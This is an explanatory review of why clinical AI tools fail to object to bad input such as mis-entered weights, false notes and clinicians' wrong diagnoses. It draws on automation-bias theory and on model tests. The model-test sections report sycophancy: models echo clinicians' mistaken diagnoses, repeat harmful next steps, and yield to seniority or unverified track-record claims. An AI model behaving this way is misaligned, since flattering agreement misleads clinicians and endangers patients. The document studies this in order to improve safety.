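# Designing clinical AI tools so that clinicians notice when the model should have objected

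## What it means for a clinical model to fail to object

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as flagging any dose above a set limit. Newer tools use learned models, especially large language models, which learn to generate text from very large amounts of writing. Both kinds rely on input from people and other systems, including patient weights, laboratory values, old notes and doctors' questions. Input is bad if it is false or unfit for use. A model fails to object when it builds on bad input without questioning it, even though the information available to it gave reason to. The clinician who reads the output is then the last person who can catch the problem before it affects the patient.

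### One wrong weight, from entry to action

A six-year-old weighs 20 kg, or 44 lb. A nurse reads 44 off a scale that shows pounds and types it into the record's kilogram field. A doctor then asks a model for the dose of a drug dosed for children at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. The model multiplies 15 by 44 and answers 660 mg, more than twice the correct 300 mg. It does not flag the weight, although the same record gives the child's age and 44 kg is a usual weight for a child of twelve or thirteen.

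Real cases follow the same course. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a 17-month-old girl who weighed 25 lb, which a triage nurse entered as 25 kg. The doctors prescribed 225 mg of an antibiotic three times a day instead of the 113 mg appropriate for her true weight, and nobody in the emergency department noticed. The girl's mother, a medical student, spotted the error on the discharge papers and called the next evening, after the girl had received four of the larger doses. The girl was not seriously harmed.

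Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports of weight errors that Pennsylvania health facilities filed over seven years. In 300 of them, pounds and kilograms had been confused. About three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, and 11 caused harm. In one case, staff recorded 55.7 lb as 55.7 kg and gave 1,100 mg of the seizure drug phenobarbital instead of 505 mg, and the patient ended up on a ventilator. These reports cover only errors that somebody found and filed, so they don't show how often clinicians miss a wrong weight.

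The best time to catch the error is when the weight is entered, because the nurse still has the child and the scale at hand. Bokser recommends scales that show only kilograms, and software that compares each new weight with the patient's last one or with a growth chart and warns the person typing. The 98th percentile for a girl of 17 months is 12.9 kg, so an entry of 25 kg would have triggered the warning. Using only kilograms is the simpler safeguard, but many hospitals still don't do it. The US Emergency Nurses Association, ENA (2025), cited a 2022 survey in which fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adults' weights only in kilograms.

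Weight warnings with a tight threshold would also interrupt staff over many correct weights. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, an account of the ordering software at a children's hospital, describes "a culture that thinks in pounds but doses in kilograms", but also many patients whose weights are extreme and correct, because chronic illness keeps some children very light and obesity makes others heavy. A looser threshold would still catch a weight of 44 kg entered for a six-year-old.

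If the weight gets past entry, the model has both the age and the weight and could ask for confirmation before calculating a dose. If it instead accepts the weight and shows only "660 mg", the reader has no reason to doubt the result. The tool could show the calculation, 15 mg/kg × 44 kg, beside the dose. Bokser wonders whether the doctor in the antibiotic case would have caught the mistake if she had had to write out "25 kilograms, or 55 pounds" herself, and answers "Perhaps so." This is speculation, and it conflicts somewhat with the same commentary's advice to keep pounds off clinicians' screens altogether. Showing a second unit may help someone reading a dose but could mislead someone entering a weight.

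The clinician reads the dose next, and the errors they can catch depend on what they compare it with. Bailey and colleagues include a case in which a physician entered 160 lb as 160 kg before treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. Nurses verified the dose against the wrong weight, and the patient bled into the chest. Automatic range checks can fail in the same way, since 660 mg is the right dose for a child of 44 kg. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Systems on Prescribing Errors in Pediatric Clinics* attributes over 83% of the errors it reviewed to missing functions that paediatricians had already recommended, including dose limits specific to age and weight. In the 660 mg example, only the age limit would help. A check has to use something other than the entered weight, such as the child's age, an earlier weight or how big the child looks.

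By the time a clinician acts on a wrong weight, it may have spread to the pharmacy system and the infusion pump. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a nurse mistakenly changed a premature infant's weight from 0.58 kg to 6 kg and corrected it within the same minute. The pharmacy still dispensed a potassium dose for a 6 kg child. Staff completed a double check, gave the drug, and had to resuscitate the infant. So a tool designed to reveal an error late must also correct every copy of it.

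### Three sorts of bad input

The misplaced 44 is a wrong data item. It is a single value with a definite meaning, and there is usually other data to contradict it. Software can check it against a range, and a clinician can check it by looking at the patient.

A false statement in the record is harder to test than a wrong number, because there is no plausible range to check it against. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. The setting seems to matter, as Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports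 that the models accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. A clinician who knows the subject can still recognise the milk advice as wrong if it remains visible in the output and has not been lost in a summary.

The bad input can also be the clinician's own mistaken view. Suppose a doctor attributes a patient's chest pain to acid reflux when it comes from the heart, and asks a model for a reflux treatment plan. The model writes a good one. A colleague might object at once, but this doctor is badly placed to do so because the plan fits the mistaken diagnosis. With the wrong weight or the milk advice, by contrast, the clinician has independent knowledge that conflicts with the output. False confirmation occurs when an aid agrees with a clinician who is wrong, and it can feel like a second opinion. It is more convincing when the doctor's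 diagnosis reappears in the output as if the model had reached it independently, an effect called content steering.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right, makes a model less likely to object. *When helpfulness backfires* reports tests in which models complied with illogical requests about medicines even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from credulity, which it defines as building on a false clinical detail. Its examples involve patients who consult a triage model with no clinician present, so the mistaken view is a patient's ("it is probably just stress"), but the distinction also applies to doctors. A range check or a search for contradictions in the record may deal with credulity, while a sycophantic model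 may need to form its view before it sees the doctor's.

### Correct reasoning from a false premise

Public discussion of language models focuses on fabrication, in which the model produces a fact that no source contains, such as an invented guideline or a laboratory result nobody ordered. A reader can expose a fabrication by looking for the source, but that check does not catch a failure to object. The record does give 44 kg, fifteen times 44 is 660, and every step from record to dose is sound, so someone who checks only the reasoning will accept the dose. A link from the dose back to the weight field, which is a good defence against fabrication, would make this error look well supported.

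Current methods for making medical calculations reliable have the same limit. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a model extracts the values from a note and a separate program does the arithmetic. One worked case estimates kidney function for an 87-year-old who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL: (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 mL/min. In the failures the paper illustrates, the system departed from the note, once by missing an inference and once because the program confused two steroids with similar names. If the note had recorded the wrong weight, the method would have worked as designed and still returned a wrong answer.

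Automated graders can miss the same errors. The unit check in *From Scores to Steps* (2025) gives a grading model the patient's note, a reference explanation and the answer, and has it judge whether the units match those the formula requires. This would catch a creatinine in micromoles per litre entered into a formula that takes milligrams per decilitre, but not our 44, which is labelled "kg" and entered into a formula that takes kilograms.

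Some studies count fabrication and failure to object together. For *Multi model assurance analysis*, researchers wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or illness, and recorded any answer that elaborated on the made-up detail as a "hallucination". Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the same work and adds that the models often expanded on the false detail. An answer that elaborates on an invented test both accepts the test, which is a failure to object, and invents what the result means, which is fabrication. The combined count is a fair measure of unsafe answers, but it is little help in choosing remedies because a link to the source exposes only the fabrication.

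A model fails to object only if it had reason to object. If the record held the figure 44 kg and nothing about the child's age or past weights, the input would be just as bad, but nothing in it would contradict the weight. The better design would then require an age before any calculation. An objection that nobody notices is a borderline case. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of patients' questions that rest on false assumptions, physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 did address the assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest answered the question as asked. Ten answers are too few to support a rate, and these were meant for patients, but a busy doctor who skims such an answer may be no better off than one whose model did not object.

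### The clinician as final filter

In *Issue Brief #27* for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, Biro and Salvador describe clinical work shifting from making decisions to reviewing a machine's, with the clinician as "the final filter". This arrangement assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently. Biro and Salvador doubt that they do, based on older research into how people work with automated systems.

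Part of their case rests on automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking, which grows under time pressure and heavy workload. It leads to two kinds of error, and a model's failure to object encourages both at once. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor who would have queried 44 kg on a paper chart accepts it on a screen that shows no warning. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when the doctor signs the order for 660 mg. A related distinction is between compliance, which is acting as if there is a problem when the aid signals one, and reliance on silence, which is acting as if there is no problem when the aid gives no signal.

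The AHRQ brief describes several other effects. People watch automated systems less closely when those systems are more reliable (automation complacency), so users of a model that is nearly always right may be the least prepared to notice when it is wrong. Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, clinicians may find it harder to think of others. They may also scrutinise an output less when it reinforces what they already suspect, which is the psychological half of false confirmation. People remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor whose software writes the notes may recall fewer of the details that would reveal a false line in the notes. Most of this comes from research on automation in general, so it provides reasonable predictions about clinicians faced with bad input, but not the size of any effect.

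Adding warnings is the obvious remedy, but it can cause alert fatigue, which is declining attention to warnings after many that were of no use. Clinicians are often right to override a warning, meaning to proceed despite it, because many warnings are wrong for the patient concerned. But the habit can carry over to a warning that matters. Bailey and colleagues describe a pharmacist who typed a patient's weight into the dose field, so that the blood thinner heparin ran at 72 units per kilogram per hour instead of 12. The pharmacist overrode a dose alert. The nurse then received another alert from the infusion pump and programmed the pump by hand. Both alerts were correct, but the patient received more than five times the intended dose for an hour.

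### The tools in use and the choices open to designers

By late 2026 these tools are part of ordinary practice. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from the start of the year, about 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise charts, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Chart summaries can easily pass on false statements in the record, while diagnostic help is more likely to be affected by the doctor's own mistaken view.

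The most closely studied product is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that it had 703,265 monthly users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. About 52% of questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that three of the study's authors work for the company, and that the study measured use, not whether the answers were right. The study also found that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, where doctors have less knowledge to help them notice a bad premise.

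On 3 December, OpenEvidence offered US hospitals free integration with their electronic health records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A tool that draws on a patient's record can take in wrong weights and false notes that no doctor typed into the question. It can also find the patient's age or an earlier weight that would give it grounds to object.

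Designers decide whether the screen shows an explanation, a stated confidence or the inputs behind an answer, and whether the clinician's view or the model's output comes first. They can include a disagreement signal, a visible mark that the output of the model, or of a second model, differs from the clinician's view, the record or another output. They can also add a forced check, a step that makes the user think or commit to an answer before accepting advice. Most of these options take up some of the time the tool was meant to save, and the AHRQ brief points out that clinicians who distrust AI enough to review its every decision may get no benefit from it.

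## Theory: what a clinician can infer from a model's silence or agreement

A model that checks its input will sometimes object to good input and sometimes stay silent about bad input. What a clinician can infer from an objection or a silence depends on how often the model makes each mistake. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling signals from noise, can be used to calculate this. Agreement needs a different calculation because the model is responding to the clinician's view.

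### Thresholds, objections and silence

In signal detection theory, a detector takes a measurement and reports a signal if the measurement passes a threshold. For a clinical model, the signal is bad input, and the measurement might be how far a child's recorded weight is from the usual weight for that age. A mistaken entry of 44 kg is far from usual for a six-year-old, but so are the true weights of a few very heavy six-year-olds. Because mistaken and correct entries overlap on this measurement, any threshold produces errors. An objection to bad input is a hit, silence about bad input is a miss, and an objection to good input is a false alarm. A lower threshold gives more hits but also more false alarms.

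The threshold is separate from the detector's ability to tell the two groups apart. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) measures that ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A designer can change the threshold with a setting but needs better data or a better model to raise d′.

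Clinicians see only whether the model objected, so they need to know how often its objections are right (the predictive value of a warning) and how often its silences are right (the predictive value of silence). Both values depend on how common bad input is.

In a hypothetical hospital ward, clinicians write 1,000 orders, 20 of them based on bad input. A talkative model objects to 80% of the bad orders and 10% of the good ones. A quiet model objects to 30% of the bad orders and 1% of the good ones.

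| | Talkative model | Quiet model |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to bad input (hits) | 16 | 6 |
| Objections to good input (false alarms) | 98 | about 10 |
| All objections | 114 | about 16 |
| Share of objections that are right | 14% | 37.5% |
| Bad inputs left in silence (misses) | 4 | 14 |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.5% | 98.6% |

The talkative model catches 10 more bad inputs than the quiet one but raises 98 more objections, 88 of them false. The predictive value of silence is high for both models mainly because 98% of the orders are good, so even a model that never objected would score 98%. Silence from the quiet model lowers the chance of bad input only from 2% to 1.4%, while silence from the talkative model lowers it to about 0.45%.

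Which model is better depends on what the errors cost. In Meyer and Kuchar's account the best threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be with bad input than with good input before an objection is worthwhile. In simplified form:

β* = (share of good input ÷ share of bad input) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With 2% bad input, the first term is 49. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the model should object only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely with bad input as with good input. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the model should object whenever the evidence is more likely with bad input. Preventing a large overdose in a child may well justify 49 needless queries, while correcting a slightly outdated height usually won't, so one threshold for every kind of input is unlikely to be right.

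### Compliance and reliance on silence

Clinicians also have a threshold for querying an order, and a warning system should move it. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, the response when the aid signals a problem, from reliance, the response when it signals none. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) explains that the two are independent in theory, because compliance should depend only on the predictive value of a warning and reliance only on the predictive value of silence.

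In the invented ward, if both errors are equally harmful, a clinician with no aid should query an order only when the evidence is at least 49 times more likely with bad input than with good input. An objection from the talkative model should lower that threshold to about 6, and its silence should raise it to about 220. For the quiet model, the figures are about 1.6 and 69. A rational clinician would therefore take the quiet model's objections more seriously than the talkative model's, but when the quiet model was silent would check almost as carefully as with no aid.

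Real people don't keep the two responses so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested 32 students in a simulation. The students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half the trials. One group had no aid, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded without a failure but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

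False alarms damaged compliance, as the theory predicts. Students whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they relied on it less and kept checking the gauge, even though silence in their group always meant that nothing was wrong. Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more, but responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds.

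Dixon and colleagues treat the lost reliance as a harm, and it was one for the false-alarm group, who gained nothing by watching the gauge. But a clinician whose model misses bad input does gain from checking. The students with the miss-prone alarm caught all but 5% of the failures it missed, though they steered somewhat worse. However, they had been told about the misses, saw a failure in half the trials on average, and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The quiet model's silence would be right 98.6% of the time, and its users might never hear about the exceptions.

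Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may undermine trust in silence because they are easier to notice than misses, so people come to see the aid as generally unreliable. They also warn that their results do not rule out a single kind of trust behind both responses. Wiczorek and colleagues made the two errors equally visible. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids, with a red or green cue before each image in the aided rounds and feedback after it. Changing how often the green cue was right had no effect on compliance with the red one. But when only 75% of red cues were right, the students did not rely on green cues at all, although 90% of those were right. Visibility alone therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same pattern in response times, though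 not in the students' own estimates, and concludes that the responses are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

Fear of missing something may be part of the explanation. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students look at an image again for a small penalty before answering. Students with a false-alarm-prone aid often looked again after both "target" and "no target" cues when the task was presented as cancer screening, but much less often when it was presented as sorting tissue types. Students whose aid was equally reliable in both directions still rechecked "no target" cues more often. The participants were students imagining a medical risk, but the result suggests that clinicians may rely less on a model's silence when they can see that the stakes are high.

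False alarms do not always harm performance more than misses do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch a display for possible collisions while performing a steering task. When the alarm produced four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less than with an alarm that made both errors equally often, but their accuracy and steering improved. The alarm with more false alarms sounded in about half of the harmless encounters, compared with 80% of the harmless trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses.

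The same trade-off applies on the invented ward. Even if clinicians acted on every objection from the quiet model, they would catch more bad inputs with the talkative model as long as they acted on more than three in eight of its correct objections. Override rates in hospital records, discussed later, show whether that rate is realistic.

*Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders* (2009) applied Meyer's distinction to a large reminder system for preventing further heart disease, and found evidence of compliance among doctors but none of reliance. A doctor may reasonably follow a reminder about cholesterol without assuming that a patient without one needs nothing. Software that reads the whole record and writes a complete plan gives a stronger impression that it has checked everything.

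### How much a second checker adds

Meyer and Kuchar also calculate the best a person and an aid can achieve together. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the pair reaches about 1.08, and a person who trusts such an aid too much can do worse than with no aid. Across the experiments they review, people tended to give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much.

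These figures are based on the assumption that the person and the aid make their errors independently. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that the two often share information, which makes the real benefit smaller. In the clot-dissolving drug case described earlier, the nurses checked the dose against the same wrong weight used to calculate it, so their check could not reveal the error. Clinicians add most when they use information the model doesn't have, such as how the patient looks.

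*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) proposes measuring a person's contribution as H(X|Y) ÷ H(X), where X is the person's action, Y is the aid's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 for clinicians who always follow the model, because its output fully predicts what they do, and 1 for those whose decisions are unrelated to its output. It measures influence rather than quality, since a clinician who ignored the model and guessed would also score 1. A score near 0 would still be a warning that the clinician is not acting as a "final filter" on the model's output. In two laboratory experiments, the measure's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual contributions. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far more capable system will contribute little, even with a major formal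 role.

### What agreement is worth

When a model agrees with a clinician, the agreement is informative only if the model would have been less likely to agree with a clinician who was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agrees, clinician right) ÷ P(agrees, clinician wrong)

To update their odds of being right after a model agrees, a clinician can multiply them by a ratio, which is how often the model agrees when the clinician is right divided by how often it agrees when the clinician is wrong. A clinician who is 80% confident in a diagnosis starts with odds of 4 to 1. If an agreeable model agrees with 95% of right diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.06, and its agreement raises the clinician's confidence only to about 81%. If a more independent model agrees with 85% of right diagnoses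 and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio is 4.25, and its agreement raises the clinician's confidence to about 94%.

In 100 such cases, the doctor is right in 80 and wrong in 20. The agreeable model agrees with the doctor in 94 cases and gives false confirmation in 18 of them. The independent model agrees in 72 and gives false confirmation in 4. It also disagrees with 12 correct diagnoses, compared with 4 for the agreeable model, so doctors who judged the two by how often they endorsed a correct diagnosis would pick the worse one. Disagreement from the independent model would lower the doctor's confidence from 80% to 43%, a good reason to reopen the diagnosis, while disagreement from the agreeable model would lower it only to 67%.

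A doctor can't easily learn these rates from everyday use, because that requires finding out which diagnoses were wrong. Researchers can estimate the rates by giving models cases with known errors, as in the tests in the next section.

A model should still take the clinician's opinion into account. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, treats a user's stated belief as evidence, so some movement towards it can be rational. The method compares a model's estimate when nobody has given an opinion, when an unspecified third party has given one, and when the user has. If the model moves further towards the user's opinion than towards the third party's, the extra movement is harder to justify unless the user is better informed than the third party. Even a rational shift makes the model's agreement less useful as a second opinion. If the model moved towards acid reflux because the doctor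 suggested it, a doctor who gains confidence from the model's answer is counting their own opinion twice.

The same circularity can affect evidence that a model supplies. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who forms a hypothesis h* from some initial evidence d₀ and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot generates a new example d₁ as if h* were true, and the user treats it as independent evidence from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses users might state and the examples they might get back, the probability they give to any hypothesis h does not change:

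E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

As a group, these users get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more confident in a first guess as examples accumulate, even without wishful thinking. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. Of those shown random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1. The unmodified model inflated confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. Doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about the hidden rule, so the effect on doctors could be smaller.

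Restricting a model to true statements only partly prevents its sycophancy from misleading users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users in 100-round conversations with a chatbot that often chose whatever response best supported the user's latest view. A chatbot limited to true statements drove fewer users to 99% confidence in a false belief than one that could invent facts, but it still misled some through its choice of facts. Telling users about the sycophancy also reduced the problem without eliminating it. Clinicians rarely spend 100 rounds on one question, so the simulated rates don't transfer to them. But a chart summary could mislead a doctor in the same way by selecting findings that fit the working diagnosis, even if every finding is true.

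### What the theory leaves out

Meyer and Kuchar say that their analysis leaves out workload. If each objection on the invented ward took half a minute to check, clinicians would spend 57 minutes on the talkative model's objections and 8 on the quiet one's. Distrusting silence also takes effort. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, gave groups of students alarms that caught between about 69% and 94% of failures. Even the worst alarm improved detection over having none, but students who had it spent more attention on monitoring and did relatively worse on another task. Onnasch and colleagues also cite a review of 22 studies, which found that people with an aid less than about 70% reliable did worse than people with none. The quiet model catches only 30% of bad input, though those studies did not always define reliability as the share of problems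 caught.

Bad input is also much rarer than the faults in these experiments. Dixon and colleagues' most false-alarm-prone aid was still right in 56% of its alarms, because half the trials contained a failure. The talkative model objects to a far smaller share of harmless cases than that aid did, but only 14% of its objections are right. If only 20 in 10,000 orders had bad input, the same model would be right in 1.6% of its objections. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how clinicians would treat warnings that are nearly always wrong.

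A deeper problem is that a language model has no fixed alarm whose absence a clinician can notice. The warning systems Douer and Meyer describe compare a measurement with a preset cutoff, whereas a language model's objection may be a refusal, a mild question or half a sentence near the end of a paragraph. Whether the model objects may also depend on how the clinician words the request, so it may have no single hit rate or false alarm rate to put into the formulas.

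Silence is ambiguous too. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, a green cue meant that the aid had examined the image and found no target. But a fluent treatment plan with no objection to the child's weight could mean that the model compared the weight with the child's age and found it plausible, that it had no age to use, or that it never made the comparison. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects behavior only when people face a noticeable choice and some risk. When a model is silent without explanation, the clinician faces a risk but may not notice that there is a choice to make. A designer could add a separate weight check that always reports its result, for example "weight plausible for age" or "weight not checked, no age recorded". A hospital could measure that check's error rates, and clinicians could tell whether it had passed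 or never run.

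## Model tests: how often language models accept bad input

To measure how often a language model accepts bad input, researchers take a patient case whose right answer they know, add a mistaken diagnosis or a false statement, and count the model's answers that build on the error. They can repeat such a test thousands of times because it needs no patients. The test also doesn't require a clinician to read the output, so it doesn't show what a doctor would have done with the answer.

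### A clinician's reasoning as bad input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran the fullest test of how a clinician's view affects a model. They started with 78 Case Records, detailed accounts of difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They dropped 17, mostly because a reader could not reach the diagnosis from the opening presentation alone. They kept the presentation from each of the other 61 and removed the doctors' discussion.

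Each model worked on each case in three conditions. In one, it saw only the case. In another, it also saw an expert's reasoning, which consisted of sensible next steps and a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses) that included the right one. In the misleading condition, Lopez and colleagues deleted the right diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. Whenever the model saw a clinician's reasoning, its prompt included instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Every condition ran 20 times per case, which gave 1,220 answers for each model setting.

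The 21 settings came from eight models: GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), Qwen3-80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025). For most of these models, the customer can choose how much reasoning the model does before answering, and each choice counted as a separate setting.

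A good model and a good doctor will often list the same diseases, so some overlap between their lists isn't evidence of steering. Lopez and colleagues defined content steering as the increase in overlap over what the model produced alone. After the model received expert reasoning, the share of answers containing at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. This steering is harder for a doctor to spot than open agreement.

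Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, though some of that gain must come from copying, since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings.

Losses varied widely around that average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, Qwen3 without reasoning lost 11.7 and GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4. These four settings account for about three-fifths of the total loss. The other 17 lost about 2.6 points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro lost essentially nothing.

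The misleading list was also fairly mild, because it contained only the alternatives that the journal's experts had considered themselves, with the right diagnosis left out. A doctor who is sure of acid reflux and mentions nothing else would be a harder test. And some models may have been trained on the published cases, which would help them give the right diagnosis despite the list and make the loss look smaller than it would be with new patients.

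Lopez and colleagues also reanalysed 92 written assessments by 28 practising clinicians from an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues. In 25 of them, the clinician had missed the right diagnosis, an error the researchers had not introduced. GPT-4o, the only model they tested on this set, behaved much as it had on the journal's cases. The clinicians' diagnoses steered it more strongly, if anything, with the share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rising from 8.3% to 79.4%.

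### Harmful next steps

A medical student drafted the bad next steps for the misleading condition, and an experienced clinician reviewed them. Clinicians then rated each step on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm, which left 246 steps with at least mild potential for harm. The published percentages imply that only 27 of these were in the top category, meaning they could cause or hasten death, so a different result on one step would change a figure in the last column by almost four percentage points.

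| Share of harmful steps that the model repeated | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In at least one of 20 runs, average of all settings | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |
| In more than half of the runs, average of all settings | 21.8% | 23.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| In at least one run, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| In at least one run, GPT-5 with high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
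| In at least one run, Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

Counting a step that appears in even one run out of 20 overstates what a doctor who asks once would see. The second row better shows what models do reliably. For example, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once, but its average overlap with the harmful list was only about half a percentage point higher than when it worked alone. Either it rarely repeated the steps, or it would sometimes have suggested them anyway.

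In 14 of the 21 settings, the more dangerous the step, the less often the model repeated it. So most models screen a clinician's plan to some extent, but GPT-4o barely did, and it repeated severe steps as readily as mild ones.

### Models that yield and models that resist

Clinicians who disagree with a model will often argue with it, and Lopez and colleagues simulated that too. When the model's list of diagnoses included the right one, they asked it to commit to a single diagnosis. The simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

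GPT-4o switched to the right diagnosis in 100% of the first group and to the wrong one in 97.0% of the second. For Llama 3.3, the rates were 100% and 99.6%. Lopez and colleagues call such models conformist. They call Qwen3 and GPT-5, both with reasoning, dogmatic. Qwen3 accepted 11.9% of right corrections and 6.6% of wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted about 27% of right corrections and between 5.6% and 7.3% of wrong ones.

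When GPT-4o changes its answer after a clinician disagrees, the clinician learns almost nothing about who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning is roughly four times as likely to change its answer when the clinician is right as when the clinician is wrong, so a change is some evidence that the clinician is right. But it also keeps nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers when corrected, and a clinician who has the right answer may waste time arguing with it or, worse, start to doubt the answer.

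The effect of giving reasons differed by model. GPT-5, run without reasoning, gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician supplied supporting points for an alternative and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of cases with supporting points and 73.9% without them. An interface that required doctors to justify their diagnosis would therefore make GPT-5 easier to mislead and Claude Sonnet 4.5 harder to mislead. A hospital would have to test the model it uses and retest it after each update.

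Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, varied the speaker as well as the argument. They tested three models (GPT-4o, a May 2026 version of Qwen3.7-plus, and the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 5) on 308 multiple-choice questions at the level of the US medical licensing exam. Each prompt contained the case and a clinician's chosen answer, and only the description of the clinician changed between prompts.

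The models deferred more to senior clinicians. When the clinician's answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the clinician's answer in 3.5% of cases for a medical student and 14.4% for a specialist in the field. The rate rose from 2.0% to 12.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 3.1% to 5.8% for Qwen3.7-plus. Some deference to specialists is reasonable, because they are more often right. But it also led Claude Sonnet 5 to give the specialist's wrong answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 5.6% for the student's. GPT-4o's deference varied with where a physician worked, which is harder to defend. It switched in 6.6% of cases for a physician at a leading academic centre and 2.8% for one at a rural hospital, although the opinion was identical.

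The models also accepted unverified claims about track records. When told that the physician had been right and the model wrong in all of the last nine cases, Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 16.6% of cases, up from 4.1% with no history, although it was shown none of those nine cases.

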